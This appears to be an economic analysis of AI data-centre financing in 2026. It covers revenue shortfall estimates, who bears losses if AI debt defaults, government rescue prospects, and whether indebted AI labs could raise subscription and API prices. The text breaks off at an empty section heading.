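In late 2026, companies selling computing capacity mostly had too little to meet demand. CoreWeave had sold out, and Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity. Anthropic's growth has slowed, but its sales would still grow almost fivefold in a year if they kept growing at the third quarter's rate.

A shortage is weaker evidence of demand if the price is too low. In slides for Markus' Academy, Van Nieuwerburgh notes that most accounts are free and asks how much people would use AI if they had to pay more than it costs to run. Hepp adds two developments that could weaken paid demand. In July 2026 a Chinese lab gave away a model that came close to the leading American ones, and American lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful systems.

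The largest published estimate of a shortfall is $4.9 trillion through 2030, from the consultancy Gartner (2026). It calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue over that period to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return, but expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Bain, another consultancy, has published similar findings.

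The gap depends heavily on how much of what customers spend on AI reaches the owners of the data centres. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner puts this share at no more than 30 per cent, with the rest going to companies that sell software and services. If the owners' $3.6 trillion is 30 per cent of the total, customers spend about $12 trillion. At 50 per cent, the owners would get $6 trillion and the gap would be about half as large. Anthropic spends about 58 per cent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, but a company selling ordinary software with an AI feature would spend much less, so the right average is hard to know.

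The other choice is the end date. Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 to 2030, with close to $2 trillion in 2030 alone. The $8.5 trillion requirement is only $1 trillion higher, so meeting it seems to mean recovering nearly all that spending by the end of 2030. Equipment bought during 2030 would have been in use for only about six months on average by then. If it lasts five years, its owner should have recovered only a tenth of the cost. Gartner still expects the 12 per cent return, but not before the end of 2032, which is bad for investors.

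A project can also miss a 12 per cent return and still make its loan payments. Hyperion's bondholders are owed 6.58 per cent. If a project with that rate earns 8 per cent, its lenders are paid in full and its owners earn less than they hoped. Gartner warns that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could face write-downs by 2030, meaning companies would have to lower the value of the assets in their accounts. A write-down uses no cash, but it can make lenders wary of giving the company its next loan.

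Even with a more favorable end date, $3.6 trillion is less than half of the planned spending, so the projection is a good reason to doubt that companies can keep building at this pace. It is a poor guide to when they would stop, because Gartner's warning assumes that they carry on as now. The obvious way to close the gap is to spend less, which would hurt the developers and neoclouds that depend on new orders.

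Gartner expects the large cloud companies to manage because they have other businesses. But it forecasts that more than 80 per cent of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). Some of these neoclouds could be taken over by buyers that repay every lender.

### Are the hyperscalers sturdier than the telecoms of 2000?

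Many of the telecoms companies that failed after 2000 had borrowed to build networks before they had enough customers. The hyperscalers, by contrast, already had very profitable businesses when they began buying AI chips. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the two booms, says that operating cash flow, the cash a company's ordinary business brings in, still pays for most of the AI buildout.

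That cushion has shrunk quickly. A decade ago, the five hyperscalers' capital spending took about 40 per cent of their operating cash flow. In May 2026, Bahure estimated that the share would reach roughly 100 per cent in 2026. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh projected that their capital spending would exceed $800 billion in 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020, and would surpass their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

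Bahure estimates that internal cash covers about 60 per cent of a $786 billion build, including projects that the companies keep off their books. That is about $470 billion, well below the roughly $650 billion that the businesses were bringing in. The other $180 billion or so presumably goes to shareholders or into reserves, so the hyperscalers could borrow less by cutting dividends and share buybacks before they cut back any projects.

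The five companies could also build less. Suppose they bring in $800 billion a year and spend $850 billion. If they halved their spending, they would have $375 billion left over each year, enough to repay within about 17 months the roughly $520 billion of ordinary bonds that Hepp counts. A telecoms start-up like Winstar could not do this, because it earned too little from customers to repay its lenders even if it stopped building.

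The big cloud companies could not cut spending that fast. They have signed many of the leases and purchase contracts behind the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion, and they would still have to pay for them. Some of their cash also comes from AI, since labs are among their biggest cloud customers. Still, a company like Microsoft or Alphabet would have to lose a large part of its older business before its own lenders were in danger. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, reached a similar view of the wider system in *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026). They judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but said the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

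The comparison with 2000 therefore holds for the debts of four of the five hyperscalers, less well for Oracle, and not for the companies that supply them. A hyperscaler can protect its own lenders by cancelling or delaying projects, but the money it saves is revenue that chipmakers, builders or neoclouds had expected. Neoclouds would probably default first because they owe the most relative to their cash, and they could default even while the hyperscalers were paying all their bills.

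## Who bears the losses when AI debt goes bad?

Neoclouds would probably default first, and their owners and lenders would then lose money in an order set by their contracts. Suppose a neocloud buys a building full of chips for $10 billion, using $1.5 billion from its owners, $2.5 billion from junior lenders and $6 billion from senior lenders. It then stops repaying its loans, and the lenders sell the building and chips.

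| Sale brings in | Owners lose | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $7 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |

Even if the sale brings in only $5 billion, the senior lenders get back 83 cents on the dollar. If a richer company had guaranteed their loan, its shareholders would cover the missing $1 billion. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve expects large technology companies to absorb some of weaker firms' losses in this way, so those large companies could lose more than their balance sheets suggest.

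### Who owns the debt

According to Lichtenberg, the Fed's November 2026 report lists the main holders of the riskier debt as high-yield bond funds (which buy junk bonds), life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles. A business development company is a fund that lends to private companies and sells its own shares to the public, so ordinary savers can invest in one.

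CoreWeave's lenders include private investment funds and funds that hold ordinary people's savings. Schmedders lists funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle among the investors in a $7.5 billion loan to the company, along with CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec. A Fidelity mutual fund held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million in August 2026, or just over 1.6 per cent of its portfolio. If those bonds became worthless, someone with $10,000 in the fund would lose about $160.

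Some of these lenders were already under strain. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, says that business development companies' prices had fallen, funds were limiting withdrawals, and the largest life insurers' leverage was near a historic high. Leverage magnifies losses. An insurer with $100 of assets and $8 of capital loses a quarter of that capital if its assets fall by 2 per cent. The strain may not have come from AI, since these funds lend to all sorts of companies, but it leaves the lenders less able to absorb AI losses.

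The safer bonds belong mostly to pension funds, insurers and ordinary bond funds. Bond index funds hold more of a company's debt as it borrows more, so their customers have been lending more to the hyperscalers without choosing to. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, argues in a paper for an ECB conference that this lending is "fundamentally sound" because the hyperscalers have strong and varied cash flows (Slok, 2026). Apollo arranges AI financing, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the hyperscalers' accounts support it for now.

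### How exposed are the banks?

The Fed estimates that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI buildout. The total covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and the utilities involved, so it includes both loans to some of the world's safest borrowers and loans for unfinished data centres.

The $1 trillion is also not an estimate of losses. If the banks lost 5 per cent of it, they would lose $50 billion, which is less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024. Banks that lend to private credit funds also have some protection. If a fund borrowed $50 from a bank to help buy $100 of loans, those loans would have to lose half their value before the bank lost anything.

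The Fed calls the banking system sound and tests the largest banks against a hypothetical crisis every year. 樊 reports that their capital is close to record levels, although they still have large paper losses on fixed-rate assets. So the banks would probably survive even a bad bust, but they might lend less to everyone else afterwards.

### One customer, several investments

When S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, meaning it might lower the rating, it did the same for Beignet and Sopaipilla, even though neither vehicle had missed a payment. A saver might own Meta's shares through an index fund, its bonds through a pension and Beignet's bonds through an insurer, and all three investments depend on Meta.

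Bondholders can lose money long before anyone defaults. A 23-year bond that pays 6.58 per cent, the rate on the Hyperion bonds, and repays its principal at the end would fall in price by about 11 per cent if buyers began to demand a yield one percentage point higher. An investor who held it for all 23 years would still get every payment unless the borrower defaulted, but one who had to sell at the lower price would take a loss.

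Schmedders reports that funds run by Pimco, one of the largest bond managers, bought about $18 billion of debt for Meta's data centre in 2025, roughly two thirds of the issue, and $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026. By late October they had sold about half of each holding at a profit, before prices fell. That reduced the risk to Pimco's customers, but other investors now own the debt they sold, about $14 billion. Michael Barr, the Fed governor, warned that it is "hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which funds are in trouble may pull out of all of them.

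When many customers withdraw from a fund at once, a fund that allows daily withdrawals often has to sell whatever is easiest to sell, such as government bonds, so the trouble spreads to investments unrelated to AI. Boris Vujčić, the vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned of this in a speech on 16 November, according to *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026). The ECB wants funds' withdrawal terms to match how quickly they can sell what they own. Limiting withdrawals prevents forced sales, but savers then have to wait for their money.

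### How worried are investors?

The New York Fed regularly asks people at banks, brokers and investment funds which shocks could threaten the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. In autumn 2026, 87 per cent of 23 respondents named AI, up from 50 per cent of 20 in the spring. A year earlier the share was 30 per cent, according to *Fed survey* (2025) by WICPA, an association of accountants in Wisconsin.

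The increase is striking, but 87 per cent of 23 respondents is only 20 people. Those who named a risk did not necessarily expect it to happen, and some answers were about high share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks rather than debt. Still, the Fed has started to prepare for a bad outcome. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff were modelling scenarios ranging from a growth boom to an AI disappointment.

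### What the ECB found

Euro-area banks have lent little to AI companies directly. By June 2026 they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The figure leaves out some lending booked outside the euro area. Borrowers had yet to draw about €11 billion of the total. Companies in trouble often draw on unused credit when nobody else will lend to them, so a bank's lending can grow just as its borrowers become riskier.

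The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in the value of AI assets would not hurt banks much directly, but could reach them through funds and other non-bank lenders. An earlier ECB simulation of a severe global shock to private credit found that direct losses in the euro area were "limited" but the wider effects were larger, particularly for insurers and pension funds, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB also found that euro-area banks have much less in private credit than they once had in American subprime mortgages, Ara reports.

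Shares are a much larger exposure than loans. Euro-area households hold about €440 billion of shares in the seven largest US technology companies, and pension funds and insurers hold about the same amount, according to *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts*, a news report on a post by ECB economists. The households' holdings alone are 18 times the banks' commitments. Households own most of these shares through funds, often without realising how concentrated their holdings are, as Il Sole 24 Ore points out. If the shares fell by 40 per cent, households would lose €176 billion, or about €500 per person. These figures probably overstate the exposure to AI, because the seven companies include Apple and Tesla.

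Christine Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, drew the same conclusion in a letter to members of the European Parliament. She expects a bust to reach Europe mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because European holdings of AI debt are still low. Those holdings may grow, however. Vujčić said that funds had greatly increased their holdings of both AI shares and AI debt, and that households were putting more of their savings into those funds (The Brussels Times, *The rush towards AI could prove costly for investors, ECB warns*, 2026).

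### How a loss reaches someone's savings

Whether savers lose money depends on what kind of savings they have.

| Savings | Who loses first | Who could lose next |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds and 401(k) retirement accounts | The saver, at once | Nobody else |
| Business development companies | The saver, who may have to sell at a discount | The fund's lenders |
| Traditional public pensions | The pension fund | Taxpayers and current workers, through higher contributions |
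| Life insurance and fixed annuities | The insurer's shareholders | Other insurers, then customers with large policies |

A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so a retired teacher's monthly payment normally stays the same when the fund loses money on a data centre. The state and its current employees have to make up the loss, usually over many years. This would apply to New York and Pennsylvania, whose pension plans have money in a Blue Owl fund.

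If an American life insurer fails, state guarantee schemes typically protect up to $300,000 of death benefits and $250,000 of an annuity, and other insurers cover the cost. Many states then let those insurers deduct some of that cost from their taxes, so taxpayers can end up bearing part of it even if no politician votes for a rescue.

Most of the direct loss would fall on wealthy people, because the richest tenth of American households own well over four fifths of household-owned shares. Other people could still lose their jobs if shareholders spend less. Economists often estimate that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar they lose in shares. At that rate, Ramzanali's $20 trillion crash would cut spending by about $600 billion a year, nearly 2 per cent of US GDP, which could easily cause a recession.

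### Would governments rescue AI companies?

The row over bailouts began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help to finance AI infrastructure. With a backstop, lenders would have relied on the US government as Hyperion's lenders rely on Meta, and OpenAI could have borrowed more cheaply. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Sam Altman issued his statement against bailouts the next day.

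David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the United States had at least five major AI developers, so others would replace one that failed. That would not help if several got into trouble together.

OpenAI still wanted other kinds of public help. In a letter in late October 2025, it had asked the White House to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit would be worth almost $2 billion on the $5.6 billion of equipment in a 200-megawatt campus. Altman also said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories.

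People who expect a rescue think promises like Sacks's would be broken in a crisis. Shares are a large part of household wealth, politicians describe AI as a race with China, and the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

The US government has rescued some failing companies and not others. It did not rescue Winstar or WorldCom after the telecoms boom, and other companies took over their networks. In 2009 it spent about $80 billion rescuing the car industry and lost about $9 billion of that, or roughly $80 per household. But General Motors and Chrysler supported hundreds of thousands of jobs, while an AI lab employs only a few thousand people.

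Officials would probably find it easier to support credit markets than to rescue a lab. In March 2020 the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds. The promise calmed investors so quickly that the Fed bought only about $14 billion worth, which it later sold without a loss. Similar support for AI bonds might cost taxpayers nothing, but it would protect investors who had been paid to take the risk.

Governments may also have less room to help than they did after 2000. In the more severe scenario in *The AI boom*, a post by ECB economists (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026), shares fall amid wider market instability that policymakers cannot easily calm. In late 2026 major central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation, and many governments already had heavy debts.

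AI borrowing could also cost taxpayers money without a bust. Slok argues that AI companies' sales of long-term bonds are helping to push up the interest rates governments pay. If yields rose by a tenth of a percentage point, a government selling $1 trillion of bonds would pay $1 billion more a year. Lagarde's letter reports no significant effect on European government yields so far, though she expects AI companies to issue many more bonds. Both claims can be true because Slok is writing mainly about US government bonds.

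### The tax breaks that already exist

The public already gives up tax revenue to data centres, whether or not their debts go bad. More than 30 American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission.

At a sales tax of 6 per cent, the exemption saves the owner of a 200-megawatt campus about $336 million on its first set of equipment. The owner saves again each time it replaces the chips, and would save about $1.3 billion on four sets over 20 years. A state that ended its exemption alone might lose data centres to other states, as supporters argue, but if every state ended its exemption, most of the data centres would still have to be built somewhere.

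Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of equipment from their federal taxable income in the year they start using it. On $5.6 billion of equipment, at a tax rate of 21 per cent, that cuts the first year's tax bill by about $1.2 billion if the company has enough profit. But the tax break is worth much less than that, because the company would otherwise have made the same deductions over several years. Compared with spreading them evenly over five years, deducting everything at once is worth about $160 million at a discount rate of 8 per cent.

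A bust would also hurt local governments that depend heavily on property taxes from data centres, such as Loudoun County in Virginia. These include taxes on the computers inside, so revenue would fall within a few years if owners stopped replacing their chips. Residents would then face higher taxes or fewer services.

### Why a saver's loss is not a price that AI users pay

Investors have been covering part of the cost of serving AI users. Suppose a lab spends $25 a month to serve a subscriber who pays $20. The lab's investors cover the other $5, or $60 a year. If the lab later fails, the investors lose that money, but the subscriber has already benefited from the lower price.

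The losses often fall on people who never used the product. A retired nurse with savings in an index fund could lose money without ever having opened ChatGPT. Subscribers' direct losses would also be in proportion to their savings, so a student who uses Claude every day but owns no shares would have none. Cancelling a subscription wouldn't recover any of the money lost.

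## Can an indebted AI company make its users pay?

An AI company that owes more than it can pay cannot bill its subscribers for the shortfall, but it can raise its prices. Higher prices bring in more money only if few enough subscribers cancel, and that has little to do with how much the company owes.

### Why a debt does not change the best price

Suppose a lab has 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, for $1 billion a month in total, and it loses 2 per cent of its remaining subscribers for every 1 per cent it raises the price. If it doubles the price to $40, only 12.5 million people stay and revenue halves. If it instead loses just 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise, about 35 million stay and revenue rises by 41 per cent.

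Economists call these a price elasticity of 2 and of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lab should raise its price, but it should have done that before it borrowed. A debt payment is the same at every price, so it cannot change which price is most profitable. The table assumes an elasticity of 2 and a cost of $10 a month to serve each subscriber.

| Monthly price | Subscribers | Monthly profit before debt | After a $300 million debt payment |
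|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | 78 million | $469 million | $169 million |
| $20 | 50 million | $500 million | $200 million |
| $25 | 32 million | $480 million | $180 million |

The lab does best at $20 with or without the debt. If the debt payment were $600 million, the lab would lose money at all three prices, and charging $25 to cover the loss would increase it by $20 million.

Some commitments could push prices down. If a take-or-pay contract has left the lab paying for idle machines, serving one more subscriber might cost it only $6 a month instead of $10. With an elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is twice that cost, so it falls from $20 to $12. At $12 the lab would have 139 million subscribers and earn $833 million a month, compared with $700 million if it kept the price at $20.

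The argument covers only money the lab already owes. A lab that lenders distrust pays more to finance its next data centre and may not build it. Computing would then be scarcer in a few years than if the data centre had been built, and prices could be higher. Every seller could charge those higher prices, including those with no debt, because the increase would come from the reduced supply of computing.

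### When a shortage of cash raises prices

AI labs may be charging less than the price that would earn them the most today. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes AI subscriptions as highly subsidised but potentially worthwhile as a way to win customers. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could buy usage that would cost $14,000 at pay-per-use prices. The difference overstates the subsidy, because few people use everything their plan allows and pay-per-use prices probably include a profit. Still, if labs are holding prices down to gain customers, they have room to raise them.

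*Capital-Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups* (Chevalier and Scharfstein, 1996) explains why a company might stop holding prices down. A low price is an investment in market share, because the company gives up profit now to have more customers later. If a recession leaves the company short of cash and it cannot borrow, it cuts this investment, so its prices rise relative to its costs even though demand is weak.

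Suppose the lab with 50 million subscribers makes $5 a month on each. If it raises the price by $5 and only 5 per cent of subscribers leave in the first year, it earns $5.7 billion that year instead of $3 billion. Suppose the higher price also costs the lab $4 billion, in today's money, because more subscribers leave later and fewer new ones join. The increase then loses $1.3 billion overall, so a lab that can borrow leaves the price alone, but a lab that needs $2 billion by December and can't get it anywhere else raises it.

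Debt can also make a company compete harder. *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) starts from the fact that shareholders cannot lose more than they put in. For example, a lab that owes $4 billion might choose between two plans. A cautious plan earns $6 billion if demand is strong and $4 billion if it is weak. An aggressive plan, with more computing to sell, earns $8 billion or $1 billion. If both outcomes are equally likely, the cautious plan earns more on average ($5 billion against $4.5 billion). But after repaying the debt, shareholders get $2 billion or nothing from the cautious plan, and $4 billion or nothing from the aggressive one. They prefer the aggressive plan because the lenders bear the loss if demand is weak.

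In the Brander and Lewis model, two companies choose how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be. Debt usually makes a company produce more, which normally lowers prices. Brander and Lewis also point out that a company can gain by driving an indebted rival into insolvency. That would give a rich competitor a reason to cut its prices just when a weaker one needs to raise them.

Povel and Raith (2004) sort the theories by whether debt makes companies more or less aggressive, and one theory on their list allows either. Which effect is stronger depends on the industry.

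### Supermarkets, airlines and the 2008 crisis

American supermarkets provided a useful test in the 1980s, when investors took over many chains in leveraged buyouts. The buyers paid mostly with borrowed money, which the chain then had to repay. This left the chain with much more debt but the same shops and customers.

Chevalier (1995), in *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?*, compared local prices before and after leveraged buyouts of supermarket chains. Prices rose where the chain's rivals also had heavy debts. Prices fell where the chain had few rivals and they had little debt, and the indebted chain tended to leave those areas.

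A companion study, *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier 1995), found that a buyout announcement raised the market value of the chain's local rivals, which suggests investors expected the indebted chain to compete less fiercely. But other chains were more likely to enter or expand in areas where many of the shops had gone through buyouts. High prices attracted new competitors, which presumably limited how long those prices could last.

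Airlines, by contrast, were more likely to start price wars when they were in worse financial condition, especially if they had a lot of debt. *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars* (Busse, 2002) found this among 14 major American airlines between 1985 and 1992. An airline was also more likely to join a price war if more of its traffic was on routes served by the airline that started it, so one troubled airline could bring down fares at healthier ones.

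The largest of these studies, *Inflation Dynamics During the Financial Crisis* (Gilchrist, Schoenle and colleagues, 2016), matched the prices that 584 American companies reported to the government with the companies' accounts from 2005 to 2012. It split the companies into two halves by the share of their assets held in cash and short-term investments. That share averaged 3 per cent in the cash-poor half and 21 per cent in the cash-rich half.

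In normal times, cash-poor and cash-rich companies' prices moved in much the same way. When credit became scarce in late 2008, the cash-poor companies raised their prices relative to their industries, while the cash-rich ones cut theirs. By the end of the year, annualized inflation was more than 25 percentage points higher among the cash-poor companies, a pace that would open a gap of about 6 per cent between the two groups' prices in three months.

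The gap was smaller in a regression that also took account of each company's sales, costs and stocks of goods. For two companies whose cash holdings differed by 32 per cent of their assets, the estimated difference in annual inflation was almost 4 percentage points during the crisis and 1.5 points outside it. The cash-poor company was also almost 14 points more likely to raise a price over three months; the usual chance was about 30 per cent. Gilchrist and colleagues found similar results using cash holdings from 2006, so the results do not depend on the crisis draining some companies' cash. Companies that kept little cash may still have differed in other ways.

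Some customers avoided the cash-poor companies' higher prices by buying elsewhere. As a result, the cash-poor companies' sales fell behind those of the cash-rich companies and were still behind in 2012.

*Liquidity Constraints, Competition, and Markup Cyclicality* calls the evidence on companies' finances and their profit margins inconclusive, and contrasts Busse's findings on airlines with those on supermarkets. The same need for quick cash could explain why supermarkets raised prices and airlines cut them. A supermarket's regular shoppers take a while to change shops, so a higher price brings in money at once. An airline with empty seats can fill them quickly by cutting fares, and each extra passenger costs very little to carry.

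An AI lab has both kinds of customer. A subscriber who has used the same chatbot for two years is like the regular shopper, and a software company that can send each request to the cheapest model is more like the airline passenger. A lab that needed money quickly might therefore charge existing subscribers more while offering discounts to win business from other labs.

A lab's incentive to cut prices also depends on how much spare computing it has. In late 2026 the labs were mostly short of it, and a lab with no spare machines gains little from a price cut that brings in customers it cannot serve. A slump in demand would leave machines idle and give the labs more reason to cut prices, as airlines do to fill empty seats. The labs would also have the most trouble paying their debts in a slump, so prices could easily fall just as the debts went bad.

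Whether an indebted AI company can raise prices also depends on its rivals. Google, Microsoft and Meta are few and rich, which most resembles the areas where supermarket prices fell after a buyout. Anthropic had well over $200 billion in cash after its share sale, which for now puts it with the companies that cut prices in 2008. OpenAI fits the cash-poor group better, since it expected to spend more than it takes in until 2030.

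### What happened to AI prices in 2026

The basic price of a subscription has barely changed. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when OpenAI launched it in 2023 and still did in October 2026. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic* listed the same price for Claude Pro in August. Both have become cheaper after inflation.

The other changes went in both directions. Most of those below come from oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）*, a Japanese list that links each price change to the company's own page. API prices are what software developers pay per million tokens (pieces of text) they send to a model or get back.

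| Date | Change | For users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | OpenAI cut ChatGPT Business from $25 to $20 a seat, billed yearly | Cheaper |
| June 2026 | Google cut its AI Plus plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month | Cheaper |
| August 2026 | Anthropic cancelled a rise in Claude Sonnet 5's API price from $2 in and $10 out to $3 and $15 | No change |
| August 2026 | OpenAI restored a five-hour usage cap on ChatGPT Plus | Worse |
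| September 2026 | OpenAI announced less usage on its $200 plan | Worse, but reversed in October |
| October 2026 | OpenAI doubled usage on its $100 and $500 plans | Better |
| December 2026 | Google scheduled a rise in the API price of two Gemini 4 models from $2 in and $10 out to $4 and $20 | Dearer |
| January 2027 | Google scheduled a doubling of the API price of two smaller Gemini models | Dearer |

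The largest price rises came from Google, which has plenty of cash, while Anthropic, with about $900 billion of commitments, cancelled the rise it had planned. This is not the pattern we would expect if debts were driving prices, because the most heavily committed labs should then have raised them most. But these are only a handful of decisions, and the old Gemini prices may have been temporary offers. They are also weak evidence of what a lab would do if it ran out of money, because none of the three has.

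Competition explains the price cuts better. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut the price of its cheapest plan around the time Meta launched its first paid plans, starting at $7.99 a month, and OpenAI was considering price cuts too. A few months after lowering prices for ordinary subscribers, Google raised them for developers.

### Usage limits and dearer plans

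A lab can also raise its price by giving people less for the same money. OpenAI said in September that it would halve the usage allowance on its $200 plan. The cut would have doubled the price per request for subscribers who used the whole allowance, but would not have affected those who used only a third of it.

Labs have reasons to do this that don't involve debt. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40 per cent of the computing it uses to answer requests. On those figures, Anthropic uses about six times as much computing per dollar of subscription revenue as per dollar of other revenue. When computing is scarce, the lab earns more by giving it to the other customers.

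When Anthropic introduced weekly usage limits in August 2025, it blamed a small number of subscribers who ran its coding tool around the clock, and others who shared or resold their accounts. In April 2026 it stopped heavy users from running other companies' AI agents on flat-rate plans, according to *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026).

But financial trouble can have the same effect on quality. Phillips and Sertsios, in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that service at US airlines, measured by lost baggage and late flights, got worse when an airline was in distress. A lab in trouble might well tighten its limits before raising the $20 price, since subscribers can easily compare prices but find it hard to tell how much usage they are getting. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) collects complaints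 from subscribers who were less upset by the limits than by how unpredictably they changed.

So far, subscribers have reversed several of the cuts. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that OpenAI gave up its plan to reduce the $200 allowance after a backlash. Megalaa and colleagues say that OpenAI's generosity also forced Anthropic to drop planned cuts repeatedly, partly to avoid bad publicity. Competition for customers made it hard for either lab to ration computing.

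Counts of these changes are unreliable. TokenPlans' *Changelog* (2026), which tracks coding subscriptions, listed five improvements and no deteriorations at OpenAI in the 90 days to 20 September. But its records began only in August, and OpenAI brought back the five-hour cap during that period, so the site either missed the change or did not count it as a deterioration.

The most visible rise is at the top of the range, where OpenAI added a $100 plan in April 2026 and a $500 plan in September. Its average subscriber may be paying more even though no existing plan's price went up. *Is Private Equity Good for Consumers* finds a similar pattern at makers of consumer goods bought by private equity funds. Their average prices rose because they sold a more expensive mix of products, not because they charged more for existing ones. A customer who chooses a $500 plan presumably thinks it is worth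 the money, so this is a much milder way of paying for a lab's debts than a forced price increase.

### Cheap plans and advertising

AI companies have introduced more cheap plans since 2025. Google and Meta sell them, and OpenAI sells one called Go for about $8 a month. The labs have withdrawn mainly cheap access for heavy users, such as Anthropic's flat-rate plans for outside agents. In June 2026, Google stopped letting its subscribers and free users run Gemini CLI, a coding tool, though developers who pay for each request kept access. Google was moving people to a newer tool at the time, so this was partly a replacement.

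Free and cheap plans increasingly come with ads. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States for free users and Go subscribers, but not for people on more expensive plans. It said the money would help it give more people access with fewer limits. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would continue to have no ads.

Advertising lets a lab earn more from its users without raising prices. If 500 million free users each brought in $1 a month, the lab would earn $6 billion a year. It would lose some of that whenever a user left, so a lab that depends on advertising has more reason to keep its free plan generous. Users give up attention and perhaps some trust in the answers, which is hard to put a price on. Advertising also attracts companies without debts, as Google's search business has shown for more than two decades.

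### How easily could customers leave?

Open-weight models limit how much any lab can charge. Their developers publish the trained model, so any cloud company can run it and sell access. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of running the machines. Morales reports that in June 2026, companies facing higher AI bills were turning to Chinese and open-source models to make their budgets last.

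Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month with a lab, $60,000 of it on routine work that an open-weight model could do for a quarter of the price. Moving that work saves $45,000 a month. If testing and rewriting the software costs $300,000, the move pays for itself in about seven months. If the lab raises its prices by 20 per cent, the saving grows to $57,000 a month and the move pays for itself in just over five months. The lab would keep the difficult work, which the open model can't do well enough, and could charge more for it.

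Individuals can switch more easily. Most plans run from month to month, and a new chatbot takes minutes to learn. The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) quotes programmers who had cancelled Claude or Cursor, a coding tool, and moved to OpenAI's Codex or the Chinese model DeepSeek. These programmers compare tools for work and post complaints about them on a technology forum, so they probably switch much more readily than the average subscriber. Someone whose chatbot remembers two years of conversations, or connects to their email and calendar, would lose more by switching.

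Large businesses fall in between. They sign yearly contracts and build AI into their own software, which makes leaving slow. But Parekh relays accounts from managers at three software companies that were buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that Anthropic ended a customer's discount once the customer had used up the amount in its contract, and the customer then had to renegotiate or pay more. OpenAI was cutting prices to catch up. Anthropic could be firmer because customers wanted its models, but companies that already use a second supplier can move some of their work if Anthropic charges too much.

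### What if there are fewer labs?

This competition could weaken if some AI companies fail. In the standard textbook model, in which identical sellers choose how much to sell, the price depends on the number of sellers. The table applies this model, assuming that each customer costs $10 to serve and that the industry loses 1 per cent of its customers if every seller raises its price by 1 per cent.

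| Number of sellers | Price |
|---|---|
| 5 | $12.50 |
| 4 | $13.33 |
| 3 | $15.00 |
| 2 | $20.00 |

Losing one of five sellers raises the price by about 7 per cent, while losing one of three raises it by a third. The real labs are not equal and their products differ, so the figures only illustrate why the first failure would matter much less than the third. If an open-weight model were good enough for most people at $14, it would stop the last two labs from charging $20.

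A failed lab might not disappear, because its models and customers would have value and a buyer could keep selling its products. But the most likely buyers are the companies with the most cash, several of which already sell AI. If Google or Microsoft bought a struggling rival, the rival's lenders might get their money back, and users would have one fewer company to switch to. Competition authorities can block such a purchase, though they have sometimes allowed mergers when the weaker company would otherwise have closed.

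The most plausible way for a bust to raise users' prices is for the surviving companies to charge more. Those companies would keep the extra money, and it would not go to the failed lab's bondholders.

### How much could a price rise bring in?

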